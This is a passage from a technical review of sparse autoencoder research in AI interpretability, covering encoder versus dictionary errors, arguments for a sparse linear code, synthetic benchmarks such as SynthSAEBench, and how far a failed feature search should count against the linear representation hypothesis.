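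TopK SAEs with 100 features are different. Their atoms had an average cosine of 0.93 with the true ones, and FISTA with their dictionary had an MCC of about 0.87 on new combinations. Yet only about half of the latents that their own encoder activated were correct, and in another experiment with 100 features their codes had an MCC of only 0.35 to 0.45. This looks like a good dictionary with a bad encoder, which is the opposite of the paper's general conclusion. (One figure caption gives TopK's cosine as above 0.9 at every size, but the text and the training curves contradict it for 5,000 features.)

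A more powerful encoder may not handle new combinations of features either. In the example with three features, Barin-Pacela and colleagues added a hidden layer of 256 units to the encoder. It then recovered the familiar combinations almost perfectly, but gave every input with the new pair a code that belonged to a familiar pair. An encoder's amortisation gap can therefore be almost zero on its training data but large on new combinations.

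### Why the dictionary is wrong

Replacing the encoder after training shows whether the original encoded activations badly, but not whether it made the dictionary worse. Training fits the decoder's atoms to the encoder's codes. If those codes are wrong, the atoms can end up pointing in the wrong directions, and adding a better encoder later won't correct them.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues' results are consistent with this explanation. With 100 features, they used DL-FISTA to continue training the dictionaries from trained SAEs. The MCC of a TopK dictionary rose from 0.87 to 0.94 within five dictionary updates, while a random dictionary started at 0.30 and needed about 50 updates to reach the same level. ReLU and JumpReLU dictionaries gave a smaller advantage over a random start, and all the starting points led to the same final MCC. A method with better codes could therefore improve the SAEs'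 dictionaries. However, DL-FISTA also uses a different penalty and updates the atoms differently, so the encoder is not the only possible cause.

More training data did not help the SAEs. With 100 features in 47 dimensions, Barin-Pacela and colleagues varied the number of training inputs from 100 to 100,000:

- DL-FISTA's MCC rose from about 0.5 with 100 inputs to 0.98 with 1,000.
- TopK and ReLU SAEs levelled off at about 0.35 to 0.45.
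- JumpReLU SAEs fell from about 0.45 to below 0.1.

Adding dimensions did not help enough either. SAEs levelled off at an MCC of 0.2 to 0.5 in layers where the oracle was nearly perfect. An appendix to the paper attributes this to the encoder, but the experiment did not vary the encoder and the dictionary separately, so the results don't show which was at fault.

DL-FISTA failed when the number of features became large. With up to 500 features, the classifier trained on its codes did better than the linear probe on new combinations (92% against 83%). With 10,000 features, DL-FISTA's MCC was only about 0.3. Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that learning large dictionaries is the main unsolved problem.

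A shortage of data could explain much of this decline, because the number of training inputs stayed at 5,000. With ten active features per input, each feature appears in about 100 inputs when there are 500 features, but in only about five when there are 10,000. DL-FISTA's MCC was also only about 0.5 with 100 features and 100 inputs, where each feature appeared about ten times. *DB-KSVD* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) cites a theoretical result that the number of samples has to grow with the square of the number of atoms, at least for Gaussian weights and noise. An experiment with 10,000 features and far more data would show whether the number of features is itself the obstacle.

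### The same comparison on language models

Without an oracle for language models, Barin-Pacela and colleagues measured how well a classifier could predict labels from each method's codes on eight text datasets. Average accuracy was:

| Input to the classifier | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 92.21% | 95.62% |
| SAE codes | 92.21% | 94.63% |
| DL-FISTA codes | 92.38% | 95.79% |

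DL-FISTA beat the TopK SAE on all eight datasets for Gemma, by 0.3 to 2.2 percentage points. Its advantage over raw activations was only 0.17 points on both models, and on Gemma it was behind on two of the eight datasets. The methods ranked in the same order as in the smaller synthetic experiments, and the experiment shows that FISTA is practical with 16,384 atoms. But DL-FISTA changes both the dictionary and the encoder, so the result does not show which change produced the improvement. The experiment also does not test new combinations of concepts, because no public benchmark holds out known combinations in text.

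In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, Mendoza-Smith (2026) took SAEs whose atoms each involve only a few neurons and replaced only the encoder, using orthogonal matching pursuit. This method picks the atom that best matches the remaining error, recalculates the weights of all the atoms chosen so far, and repeats until it has k atoms. It improved reconstruction of real activations, so part of the original error came from the encoder. However, better reconstruction is little evidence that the dictionary was right.

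O'Neill and colleagues compared three methods on GPT-2 Small, each with its own dictionary of 16,896 atoms. They asked GPT-4o to explain what each feature responded to, and tested how well another copy of GPT-4o could predict from the explanation when the feature was active. The median F1 score was 0.83 for an encoder with a hidden layer and about 0.6 for both a standard SAE and a per-input method. If one-pass encoding were the main problem, the per-input method should have done better than the SAE, but they suspect that they had not trained the per-input method well enough.

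Valentin and colleagues found little sign that SAEs learn worse dictionaries than other methods. Their algorithm has no trained encoder and alternates between finding codes by matching pursuit and adjusting each atom to fit the inputs that use it. On Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, it performed about as well as SAEs on six measures from SAEBench, a public set of tests for SAEs. They conclude that SAEs find strong solutions, but both methods may instead have learned bad dictionaries. In the synthetic experiments with 5,000 features, DL-FISTA and the SAEs also had similar scores, and both had learned the wrong atoms.

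## Arguments that a sparse linear code exists

On synthetic data, researchers know that a sparse code exists because they built the activations from one, using a known dictionary. They have no such dictionary for a language model, so they need another reason to think that one exists.

### What one success or many failures would prove

A sparse linear code exists, for given values of M, k and ε, if there is a dictionary of M atoms such that, for nearly all inputs, some code with at most k non-zero weights reconstructs the activation with an error of at most ε. One dictionary that meets this condition, together with its codes, proves that such a code exists, regardless of how researchers found it or how many other attempts failed.

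An SAE that misses the condition shows only that its own atoms and codes are not good enough, and infinitely many other dictionaries remain. Finding the sparsest code for a given dictionary is also NP-hard, as Klindt and colleagues point out, so a researcher could have the right dictionary and not recognise it. Disproving the claim that a sparse linear code exists would require ruling out every dictionary of M atoms.

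That is possible in principle, because a sparse code excludes most of activation space. The interpretability researcher stefanhex illustrates this in *stefanhex's shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, with eight features in three dimensions. If only one feature can be active at a time, every activation lies on one of eight lines. If two can be active, it lies on one of 28 planes. If three can be active and weights can be negative, it can lie anywhere, so the claim excludes nothing. In a real layer, k should be far smaller than the number of dimensions. The point halfway between two activations needs up to 2k atoms, so it should usually be one that the network never produces.

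### What theory predicts

A proof could show that a linear code exists without anyone finding the dictionary. Kiho Park and colleagues and Yibo Jiang and colleagues both published theoretical results in 2024, which Lee and colleagues review. Both start from the way a language model predicts the next word y:

P(y | x) = softmax(h · u_y)

Here h is the activation in the last layer and u_y is a fixed vector for each word. Comparing two words gives

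log [P(king | x) / P(queen | x)] = h · (u_king − u_queen)

The model's preference for "king" over "queen" is a linear function of h by construction. If other word pairs that differ in gender have roughly the same difference between their vectors, gender has a direction. Park and colleagues show that the direction for reading such a concept is the same as the direction for changing it, given a suitable way of measuring angles. Jiang and colleagues show that the softmax and the usual training loss promote this structure.

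These results cover only the last layer, because the equation contains no other activation. They also don't imply sparsity, since the preference is linear in h whether h is a sum of 20 atoms or of 4,000. Even in the last layer, Park and colleagues found no direction in LLaMA-2 7B for parts and wholes, though they did find directions for gender and for countries and their capitals. Jack Merullo and colleagues found that a relation tends to be linear when its two terms often occur together in the training data, as countries and capitals do. They found no linear representation of less frequent pairs, such as companies and their chief executives.

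Klindt and colleagues describe a more general theorem, by Patrik Reizinger and colleagues, about networks that learn to classify. It assumes that hidden variables z generate the data and that a network with a linear classifier on top reaches the lowest possible loss. Under these and some further assumptions, the network's activations are a linear function of z, even if the process that turns z into data is highly non-linear. The theorem therefore derives the additive form of the hypothesis from the training task. But it also assumes that z lies on a sphere and requires the layer to have as many dimensions as there are hidden variables. The second requirement excludes superposition, which is the main reason for using SAEs. Zhou and Klindt's result allows more variables than dimensions, but only if the layer is wide enough for the classification task.

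Geometry shows only that a large dictionary would fit in a network's activation space. In *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025) derive a bound from the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which concerns how many nearly perpendicular directions a space can hold. By their formula, 4,096 dimensions can hold 131,072 directions with no pairwise cosine above 0.24. Trained SAEs often contain pairs of atoms that overlap more than the bound requires. Either these SAEs learned mixtures of features, or the networks do not spread their features out as far as they could.

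### Single directions found with labels

With labelled inputs, a researcher can look for one direction without an SAE, for example by averaging the activations of French sentences and subtracting the average for all other sentences. In the four-neuron layer, if questions are equally common in both groups, their contributions cancel and leave (3, 0, 0, 0), which is the direction for French times its weight. As stefanhex explains, this difference of averages can give the feature's direction in cases where the best linear classifier gives a different one. This method works only if the feature is uncorrelated with the others.

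The researcher can then test the direction by intervention. For example, Nanda and colleagues changed their Othello model's moves by adding vectors that switched discs between the player to move and the opponent. A successful intervention is good evidence that the model has a direction for that feature and uses it.

A researcher could confirm a thousand directions and still not know whether a few directions are enough to rebuild the activation for each input. Any 4,096 linearly independent directions can rebuild every activation in a 4,096-dimensional layer, but usually with every weight non-zero, so the resulting code is not sparse.

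Adding directions for individual attributes also fails to distinguish some inputs. Klindt and colleagues give the example of two pictures, one with a blue triangle and a red square, the other with a red triangle and a blue square. Adding the directions for "blue", "triangle", "red" and "square" gives the same activation for both pictures. A network that distinguishes them must store something else, such as a direction for "blue triangle", or use a code that is not a sum.

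### Features that a later method finds

A new method sometimes finds features that an earlier one missed. For example, centring the activations revealed many more concepts in the protein model ESM3. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* separates the latents of a larger SAE that carry information the smaller SAE lacks from those that give a sparser description of information it already has. Only the first group shows that the smaller SAE missed something.

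Researchers sometimes extend this pattern to features that no method has found. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) cites an example from Templeton and colleagues, whose SAE with 34 million latents had features for only about 60% of London's boroughs. Claude 3 Sonnet, the model they studied, could list all the boroughs, which suggests that larger SAEs would find more of these features. The model's answers show that it stores the other boroughs' names somewhere. But it might assemble a name from several features or retrieve it in a later layer, so the layer they studied need not have one direction per borough.

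A wider dictionary can also improve the fit without finding anything the network uses.

### How existence becomes trivial

If a dictionary has one atom for every activation in the dataset, each activation has a perfect code with a single active atom. This holds for any dataset, even random numbers. The claim that a sparse linear code exists is therefore trivially true unless it limits the size of the dictionary.

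Clustering is a practical version of this construction. The k-means algorithm divides activations into groups and replaces each activation with the centre of its group. The centres are the atoms, and each input uses exactly one, with weight 1. The researcher stefanhex applied k-means to 512-dimensional activations from Pythia-70M, using as many clusters as existing SAEs had latents (about 4,000 or 16,000). Clustering explained 72 to 87% of the variance. The original type of SAE explained a similar share, while better types explained more, often over 90%.

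An earlier version of this comparison made SAEs look much worse because it mixed two definitions of explained variance. Both subtract a ratio of squared error to variance from one, but the first computes the ratio from totals over all inputs, while the second computes it for each input and then averages. Suppose two inputs have squared distances of 100 and 1 from the mean, and squared errors of 10 and 0.5. The first definition gives about 90%, and the second gives 70%. After correcting the mistake, stefanhex concluded that the result was evidence neither for nor against SAEs.

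The comparison does weaken the common argument from explained variance. *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* (2023) reports that sparse codes with eight times as many atoms as dimensions explained over 90% of the variance in every model tested. This is weaker evidence for a sparse linear code if one active atom can explain up to 87%, although the two figures come from different models and activations.

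Clustering's success shows that Pythia's activations are highly structured. If they were random noise spread equally over 512 dimensions, 16,384 clusters could explain less than 4% of the variance in new inputs. The structure could consist of clusters, sums of features, or both. *SplInterp* (2025) shows that SAEs generalise k-means. In a small test with three clusters of points in a plane, a TopK SAE had a lower error than k-means, but a higher error than k-means with an extra direction of variation for each cluster.

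Peng and colleagues compared k-means with SAEs on text embeddings. Adding clusters to k-means only divided the texts into smaller groups, while larger SAEs kept about as many broad features as smaller SAEs and added narrow ones. This is expected if texts combine broad and narrow features, and it is better evidence than explained variance that the embeddings are sums of features.

### Non-linear maps that fit any algorithm

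Existence claims also become trivial if arbitrary non-linear maps are allowed. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves this for causal abstraction, which explains a network by matching it to an algorithm with named intermediate values.

Researchers choose a reversible map φ that divides the activation into parts, one for each intermediate value. They then run the network on two inputs, use φ to replace one part of the first activation with the same part of the second, and convert the result back into an activation. The intervention succeeds if the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts. Most researchers restrict φ to linear maps.

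Sutter and colleagues prove that without this restriction, almost any network can be matched to any algorithm for the same task. They mainly assume that different inputs have different activations and that each layer can lead to every possible output. Roughly, the proof works because φ can act as a lookup table. It can assign each activation the intermediate values that the algorithm would have computed, even if the network doesn't compute them, and convert every altered combination of those values into an activation that produces the required output.

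Sutter and colleagues also tested this on a task in which a language model completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". With non-linear maps, interventions succeeded 100% of the time in models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The smallest trained Pythia models can't do it either, but the researchers could still match them to the algorithm.

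If any map is allowed, no experiment can refute the claim that a network represents a feature in some way. Requiring a linear map makes refutation possible, but this is not evidence that networks store features linearly. Measuring how complex the map needs to be could be more informative. As the Pythia models trained, simpler maps became sufficient for a perfect match, so training had changed something that a test that allows any map could not detect.

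### Limiting size, sparsity and error together

A meaningful claim about a sparse code has to limit the number of atoms, the number active at once, and the reconstruction error together. If the number of atoms is unlimited, each activation can have its own atom. Any set of directions that spans the space satisfies the claim if any number of atoms can be active at once, and any dictionary does if the error can be arbitrarily large.

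Kola Ayonrinde, Michael Pearce and Lee Sharkey proposed in 2024 to combine these costs by measuring description length, the number of bits needed to send the activations. This count includes the dictionary as well as the codes, so a larger dictionary is worthwhile only if it shortens the codes by more bits than it adds.

Our example has a million activations with 1,000 entries each, and every number takes 8 bits. We assume that all the methods below are equally accurate. The table divides the bits needed to store the dictionary equally among the activations.

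| Method | Atoms | Active atoms | Dictionary bits per activation | Code bits per activation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send every entry | none | none | 0 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Any 1,000 independent directions | 1,000 | 1,000 | 8 | 8,000 | 8,008 |
| One atom per activation | 1,000,000 | 1 | 8,000 | 20 | 8,020 |
| Sparse code | 10,000 | 20 | 80 | 440 | 520 |

The sparse code uses 14 bits to identify each active atom and 8 bits for its weight. The sparse dictionary reduces the total number of bits by more than 90%, while the two trivial dictionaries don't reduce it at all.

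This saving depends on both codes being equally accurate. If the sparse code leaves 10% of the variance unexplained and the receiver needs the original precision, the sender must also transmit the errors. These take about 6.3 bits per entry if spread evenly, which brings the total to roughly 6,900 bits. Researchers therefore need to decide how much error is acceptable before they can say whether a code is short.

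One test is to measure how the reconstruction error affects the network. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from their SAE with 16 million latents, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. By this standard, the result from even an SAE this large is far from proof that a complete sparse code exists.

Another possible sign of a sparse code is a bend in the curve of reconstruction error against L0. If every activation were a sum of exactly k atoms, the error of an SAE with the right dictionary would fall until L0 reached k and then level off. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports a curve with no bend and treats this as some evidence that there is no single correct decomposition. The evidence is weak because a bend would be hard to see if the number of active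 features varied between inputs or the dictionary were incomplete.

A short description doesn't show that the network uses the atoms, because merging two features that always occur together also shortens it.

### Testing what existence would imply

Peng and colleagues assume that a sparse code exists and test the consequences. They prove that if the inputs are varied enough, no other exact dictionary can have a smaller maximum number of active atoms per input. An exact dictionary with fewer atoms would need at least twice as many active atoms for some inputs. They acknowledge that the theorem does not show such a code exists, and that its strong conclusion could make the hypothesis seem less plausible.

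The experimental support is that SAEs of different sizes, and SAEs trained on different data, agree with each other. A true sparse code would explain this agreement, and principal component analysis did not produce it. The theory's most distinctive prediction, that a broad feature can disappear in medium-sized SAEs and return in larger ones, has weaker support. Peng and colleagues observed this with the feature "starts with A", but their larger SAEs also had more active latents, with k rising from 32 to 128. When they gave the smaller SAEs the same k as the largest, the feature no longer disappeared, so the limit on active latents is a more likely cause than dictionary size.

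Their tests used embedding models, and they suggest that others repeat them on the internal activations of language models.

### What SAEs leave unexplained

If activations are sparse sums of directions, larger and better SAEs should explain more and more of them. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the part that SAEs fail to explain. They fitted a matrix B that predicts an SAE's error from the activation:

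h − ĥ = Bh + r

They call Bh the linear error and the remainder r the nonlinear error. If an SAE lacks some features whose directions overlap little with the others, a linear map can read those features from h, so they should appear in Bh.

For SAEs on two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, the linear map explained 15% to 72% of the variance in the error. SAEs tend to make their reconstructions too small, but this was not the main reason the error was predictable. If it had been, Bh would have pointed in nearly the same direction as h, but the cosine between them was only about 0.5.

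In the middle layers, with L0 held roughly constant, wider SAEs had less linear error but about the same nonlinear error. One would expect the linear error to fall if wider SAEs were learning missing features. In some other layers the nonlinear error also fell slightly with width, though there were too few SAEs to be sure. Engels and colleagues also extrapolated the total error to larger SAEs, and it levelled off above the nonlinear error. This suggests that some linear error would remain at any width.

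They then tested whether the nonlinear error also consisted of missing features:

- New SAEs left 59% of the variance in the nonlinear error unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear error. Their latents were also about five percentage points harder to interpret.
- Replacing the original SAE's encoder with a search for each input reduced the total error by 3 to 5%, but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged.
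- Adding either part back to the SAE's reconstruction improved the language model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size, so the nonlinear error was not harmless noise.

To interpret these results, Engels and colleagues suppose that an activation is a sparse sum of features plus a dense component, which could be noise or something non-linear. An SAE's error then has three sources: features it lacks, the dense component, and mistakes on features it has learned. They suggest that the nonlinear error comes mostly from these mistakes, and that the dense component explains the linear error that remains however wide the SAE is. On this interpretation, the evidence for structure that is not sparse and linear comes from the remaining linear error rather than the constant nonlinear error.

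They checked the method on artificial activations built from an SAE's own atoms. They added noise to the activations to imitate a dense component, and to the reconstructions to imitate mistakes. Their estimates of the two correlated with the added noise at 0.98 and 0.90. But the method failed when they built activations from random directions, because the estimated nonlinear error changed with the number of missing features even though they had added no noise. The method may therefore be misleading if a network's real directions are unlike an SAE's atoms.

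Another test by Engels and colleagues supports a sparse linear code. If atoms are perpendicular and each feature always has the same weight when active, the squared length of h is a linear function of h. They found that a linear map could predict this squared length almost perfectly, and called the result reassuring for the hypothesis. But dense activations can also pass this test if their mean is large. For Gaussian noise spread equally over all dimensions, with a mean three times as long as the vector of standard deviations (γ = 3 in Simon and colleagues' measure), a linear map would explain 95% of the variation in squared length.

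A purely sparse and linear code could also produce a persistent nonlinear error. In the earlier example of two features stored in one number, h = z₁ − z₂, an SAE might learn only the first feature. Its error would then be about −z₂, entirely because it missed a linear feature. But a linear map of h can predict only about half of the variance in that error, so the rest would count as nonlinear.

The fixed L0 is another possible cause. Many of these comparisons used SAEs with an L0 of about 60, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's results for Gemma-2-2B suggest that the right value may be closer to 200. If so, even an SAE with every true atom would leave out most of the active features on a typical input, and making it wider would not help. Engels and colleagues found that the nonlinear error fell as L0 rose. Repeating their analysis across SAE sizes at an L0 of 200 would help show how much of the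 persistent error comes from this limit.

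## Benchmarks built from known features

On synthetic data, researchers can measure the share of features that a method misses. They need that share to decide how much a failed search should count against the linear representation hypothesis.

Many synthetic experiments use a few features and a design made for one paper, so their results are hard to compare. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) introduced a larger standard dataset with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. The linear representation hypothesis is true of these data by construction.

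### How SynthSAEBench works

The feature directions start as random vectors of length 1, and a short optimisation then pushes them apart. The average cosine similarity between a feature and its closest neighbour is still about 0.15. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would overlap about this much in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B.

A program generates each activation in five steps:

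1. Draw a random number for every feature, with weak correlations between features, and switch on each feature whose number exceeds its threshold.
2. Switch off every child feature whose parent is off. There are 128 family trees, which contain 10,880 of the features. The other 5,504 have no relatives.
3. If several children of one parent are on, keep one at random. An animal can be a dog or a bird, for example, but not both.
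4. Give each active feature a weight, on average between 4 and 5, and make a child's weight larger when its parent's is.
5. Multiply each direction by its weight, add the results together, and add a small constant vector.

The thresholds make some features much more common than others, as with words in a language. Base frequencies range from 40% of inputs down to 0.05%, and on average 34 features are active at once.

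The benchmark has two main scores. One is the MCC, the average absolute cosine between atoms and true features after the best one-to-one pairing. A perfect dictionary scores 1, and random atoms would score roughly 0.15. The MCC here compares directions, whereas Barin-Pacela and colleagues used it to compare codes.

The F1 score measures whether latents activate on the right inputs. It treats each latent as a detector for the true feature that best matches its atom. If a feature and its latent are each active on 100 inputs, with 88 in common, F1 is 0.88. Accuracy would be a poor measure, because a detector that never activates is 99.9% accurate for a feature that is active on 0.1% of inputs.

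Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend training SAEs with 4,096 latents, a quarter as many as there are features, because they expect a language model to have more features than any SAE has latents. An SAE this small has to leave out most features, which encourages hedging. They regard this as part of the problem an SAE should solve.

### What the SAEs recovered

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of SAE at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five seeds each. Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1, even though they reconstructed activations poorly. Their F1 peaked at about 0.88, while logistic-regression probes trained with labels for the 4,096 most common features averaged 0.974.

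The probes show that a linear method could read the information, although 768 dimensions is well below the roughly 2,000 that Garg and colleagues' worst-case formula gives.

The gap between 0.88 and 0.974 partly reflects how the two methods were scored. The researchers tuned each probe's threshold to maximise its F1, but counted a latent as active whenever it was above zero. The SAE score is also an average over latents, so two latents that detect the same feature can both score well, and a feature that no latent matches does not lower the average. An F1 of 0.88 therefore does not mean that the SAE found 88% of the features.

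Matching Pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction but poor MCC and F1, the opposite of Matryoshka SAEs. They have no separate encoder and choose atoms one at a time by matching pursuit. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256, which makes the features overlap more, the other SAEs explained less of the variance. Matching Pursuit SAEs explained more, but their MCC and F1 fell. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that more flexible encoding can exploit accidental overlaps between directions to reconstruct activations without learning the features.

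### A method that recovered nearly all of them

Later results make that conclusion about flexible encoding look too general. *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) introduced BeFOND, which also has no encoder. It estimates the probability that each latent is on and revises these probabilities over many rounds. In each round, latents with overlapping atoms suppress one another, so once one latent accounts for part of the activation, that part no longer counts as evidence for the others. FISTA removed the false weights from the French question in a similar way.

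BeFOND also trains its atoms with a natural gradient instead of ordinary gradient descent. Under ordinary gradient descent, the atom for a feature active on 0.1% of inputs learns only a hundredth as fast as the atom for one active on 10%. A natural gradient measures each step by how much it changes the model's predictions, which cancels this difference under idealised conditions. Vafaii and colleagues prove that, with the codes held fixed, the ratio between ordinary gradient descent's speeds in its fastest and slowest directions is at least the ratio between the highest and lowest feature frequencies. That frequency ratio is 800 for SynthSAEBench's base frequencies. Adam, the optimiser most SAEs use, reduces the bound to about 28.

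They tested the method with 16,384 latents, one for every feature and four times the recommended number. They also switched off the rule that scales a child's weight by its parent's. The F1 scores in this table are averages over true features, so a missed feature does lower them:

| Method | MCC | F1, all features | F1, rarest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.536 | 0.445 | 0.298 |
| BatchTopK, retuned | 0.812 | 0.683 | 0.585 |
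| JumpReLU | 0.483 | 0.326 | 0.187 |
| JumpReLU, retuned | 0.861 | 0.849 | 0.729 |
| Matryoshka | 0.583 | 0.546 | 0.405 |
| Matryoshka, retuned | 0.841 | 0.835 | 0.846 |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.813 | 0.783 | 0.824 |
| BeFOND | 0.898 | 0.970 | 0.952 |

BeFOND's F1 of 0.970 almost equals that of the labelled probes, and it covers all 16,384 features, while the probes covered only the most common quarter. The score isn't directly comparable with the earlier 0.88, because the width, data and averaging method all differ. At the recommended width of 4,096, BeFOND's MCC was 0.81, compared with 0.76 for Matryoshka SAEs.

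The SynthSAEBench data also suit BeFOND, whose latents are either on or off, because a feature's weight usually varies by little more than a tenth of its average. Features whose weight varies widely could be harder for BeFOND to recover.

Retuning made nearly as much difference as the new method. With the original training recipe, about half of the JumpReLU SAE's latents were dead. Resetting dead latents during training, together with a different sparsity target and learning-rate schedule, left 367 dead and raised the MCC from 0.48 to 0.86. The retuned results come from one seed each. A researcher who had seen only the original score might have blamed the JumpReLU architecture, when the low score was mostly due to the training recipe.

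Before retuning, Matching Pursuit did better here than the other standard SAEs. At a width of 4,096, it ranked below Matryoshka and JumpReLU SAEs in 768 dimensions but above both in 256, where features overlap most. Its poor recovery in the original benchmark therefore depended on the conditions. BeFOND, which also has flexible encoding, recovered the most features. Removing the suppression between its latents in 256 dimensions lowered its MCC from 0.69 to 0.28, so flexible encoding helped it find the right atoms.

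### Uneven frequencies

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built a simpler dataset with far less room for its features. It has 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at once and no correlations or hierarchy. They gave their SAEs the correct number of latents and L0.

When all features were equally common, TopK SAEs recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had an atom with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

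Korznikov and colleagues then varied how often each feature was active, from about 6% of inputs down to 3 in a million. All four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK's recovery fell to 43%, and the other three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, almost all of them among the most common. Explained variance can be high despite such low recovery because the most common 8% of features in these data account for about 55% of all the times a feature is active.

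The slow learning of rare features that Vafaii and colleagues describe probably contributed. Feature frequencies here differ by a factor of about 20,000, so even with Adam the slowest direction would be learned at least 140 times more slowly than the fastest. But slow learning cannot explain the failures that occurred when frequencies were equal.

BatchTopK's failure there is also strange, given that TopK succeeded. The number of active features varies between inputs in these data, so BatchTopK's greater freedom should have helped. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit leaves training less room to find alternative solutions. A researcher could test this by copying the trained TopK weights into a BatchTopK SAE and comparing its loss with the original BatchTopK run's. If the copy has a lower loss, the original run stopped at a poor solution.

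### Were the problems solvable?

Barin-Pacela and colleagues' condition, with C = 2, implies that an oracle needs about 2k ln(N/k) dimensions to recover the codes when k of N features are active.

| Dataset | Features | Average number active | Dimensions needed | Dimensions available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthSAEBench | 16,384 | 34 | 420 | 768 |
| Korznikov and colleagues | 3,200 | 20 | 203 | 100 |

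In SynthSAEBench, even an input with 70 active features, twice the average, would satisfy the condition, so the failures on this benchmark are not due to activations lacking the necessary information.

The smaller dataset fails the condition by a factor of two, so even an oracle would probably get many codes wrong. TopK still found almost every direction in the same data when frequencies were equal, so failing the condition doesn't by itself explain why other SAEs failed. The condition is about recovering the code for each input, and errors on individual inputs can average out when a method learns the dictionary. With uneven frequencies, it is harder to tell whether the condition explains the failures, because the formula assumes that all features are equally common. TopK's 43% does show that finding more than 9% was possible.

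Korznikov and colleagues argue that a more realistic dataset would only be harder. Adding correlations would make it harder, but their dataset is already unusually crowded. If 100 of a million features were active in a 4,096-dimensional layer, the layer would need only about 1,840 dimensions. But if 200 of a million were active in a 2,304-dimensional layer of Gemma-2-2B, that layer would need about 3,400, so it would fail too. Nobody knows how many features either kind of model has, or how many are active at once.

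### Other tests with known answers

The Linear Representation Bench, from Tang and colleagues, is the dataset of 1,000 features in 768 dimensions on which ReLU SAEs recovered none of the features. It is much less crowded than the other two, since its features need only 92 dimensions by the same formula. In the main comparison, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs each recovered about 84% of the features, and JumpReLU SAEs recovered none.

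These percentages depend heavily on the cosine threshold of 0.95. TopK's average best cosine was 0.983, so many of the features it missed were probably near misses. ReLU's average was 0.205, not far above what 16,000 random directions would give. The measure also uses the encoder's directions instead of the decoder's atoms, and when features overlap, a good encoder's directions need not match the features exactly. JumpReLU failed completely here but did well on SynthSAEBench, which also suggests that the training recipe matters.

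Semi-synthetic models are a compromise between artificial activations and a real language model. InterpBench, which Gupta and colleagues published in 2024, is a collection of transformers trained to carry out known algorithms. It tests methods for finding what each part of a network does. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso note that it is not directly applicable to SAEs, which have to be tested against a known dictionary of directions.

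Known features can also expose faults in the measures researchers use on real models. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench and added several deliberately damaged SAEs and a perfect one built from the true features. Some of the concepts to detect were single features and others were combinations, much as a model might store "the letter L" as separate features for the capital and lower-case forms.

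One of the measures, spurious correlation removal, starts with a classifier that relies on an unwanted property. It scores an SAE by how much of this bias disappears when the latents most associated with that property are switched off. Chanin found that when the test switched off many latents, the scores were negatively correlated with true quality, so a researcher using this setting would tend to prefer the worse SAE. Probes restricted to a few latents were more reliable, especially when the test covered many datasets.

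### Where the fault lies

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude from their results that the bottleneck is SAEs and their training, not the linear representation hypothesis. This must be right for SynthSAEBench, because the hypothesis is true there. BeFOND's results strengthen the point by showing that a different method can find most of what the standard SAEs missed.

The benchmark shows that SAEs can fail even when the linear representation hypothesis is true, so their failure on a language model is, alone, only weak evidence against the hypothesis. But the benchmark doesn't show that the hypothesis is true of any language model. SAEs could be poor at finding linear features, and language models could also store some features in another way.

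Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also describe the benchmark as a lower bound on difficulty, arguing that a method that fails on it is very unlikely to work on a real model. Whether this is true depends on the benchmark's settings, because a real model may have nonlinear features that make it harder, but it may also have fewer active features or less overlap, which would make it easier.

### How far a null result moves the odds

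Bayes' rule gives the strength of a null result as a number. Suppose a researcher is unsure whether a network stores a certain feature as a direction, searches for it with an SAE, and finds nothing. Then

new odds against = old odds against × P(nothing found | not stored) / P(nothing found | stored)

The denominator is the method's miss rate, m. The numerator cannot be more than 1, so a null result can multiply the odds against the feature by at most 1/m. Using the recovery rates from Korznikov and colleagues, and starting from even odds:

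| Method and data | Share missed | Largest change in odds | Highest new probability that the feature is not stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three SAEs, uneven frequencies | about 92% | 1.09 times | 52% |
| TopK, uneven frequencies | 57% | 1.75 times | 64% |
| TopK, equal frequencies | 0.1% | 1,000 times | 99.9% |

With the three weaker SAEs, the null result is almost worthless. With TopK on equally common features, it would be close to decisive.

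The real change is smaller if the method sometimes reports features that aren't there. If it reported 5% of absent features, the numerator would be 0.95, and the change in the first row would drop from 1.09 to 1.03. This rate may be well above zero, because a dictionary with tens of thousands of latents gives many opportunities for a chance match.

Repeating a weak test does not necessarily make it strong, because the failures may not be independent. In these experiments, the SAEs found common features and missed rare ones, so a search for 100 rare features would probably fail 100 times whether or not the network stored them. Treating those failures as independent would raise the factor of 1.09 to about 4,200 and overstate the evidence. The overall miss rate of 92% is also misleading for any particular feature. Missing a very common feature could be strong evidence even with a poor SAE, while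 missing a very rare one may be no evidence at all.

The calculation makes several assumptions:

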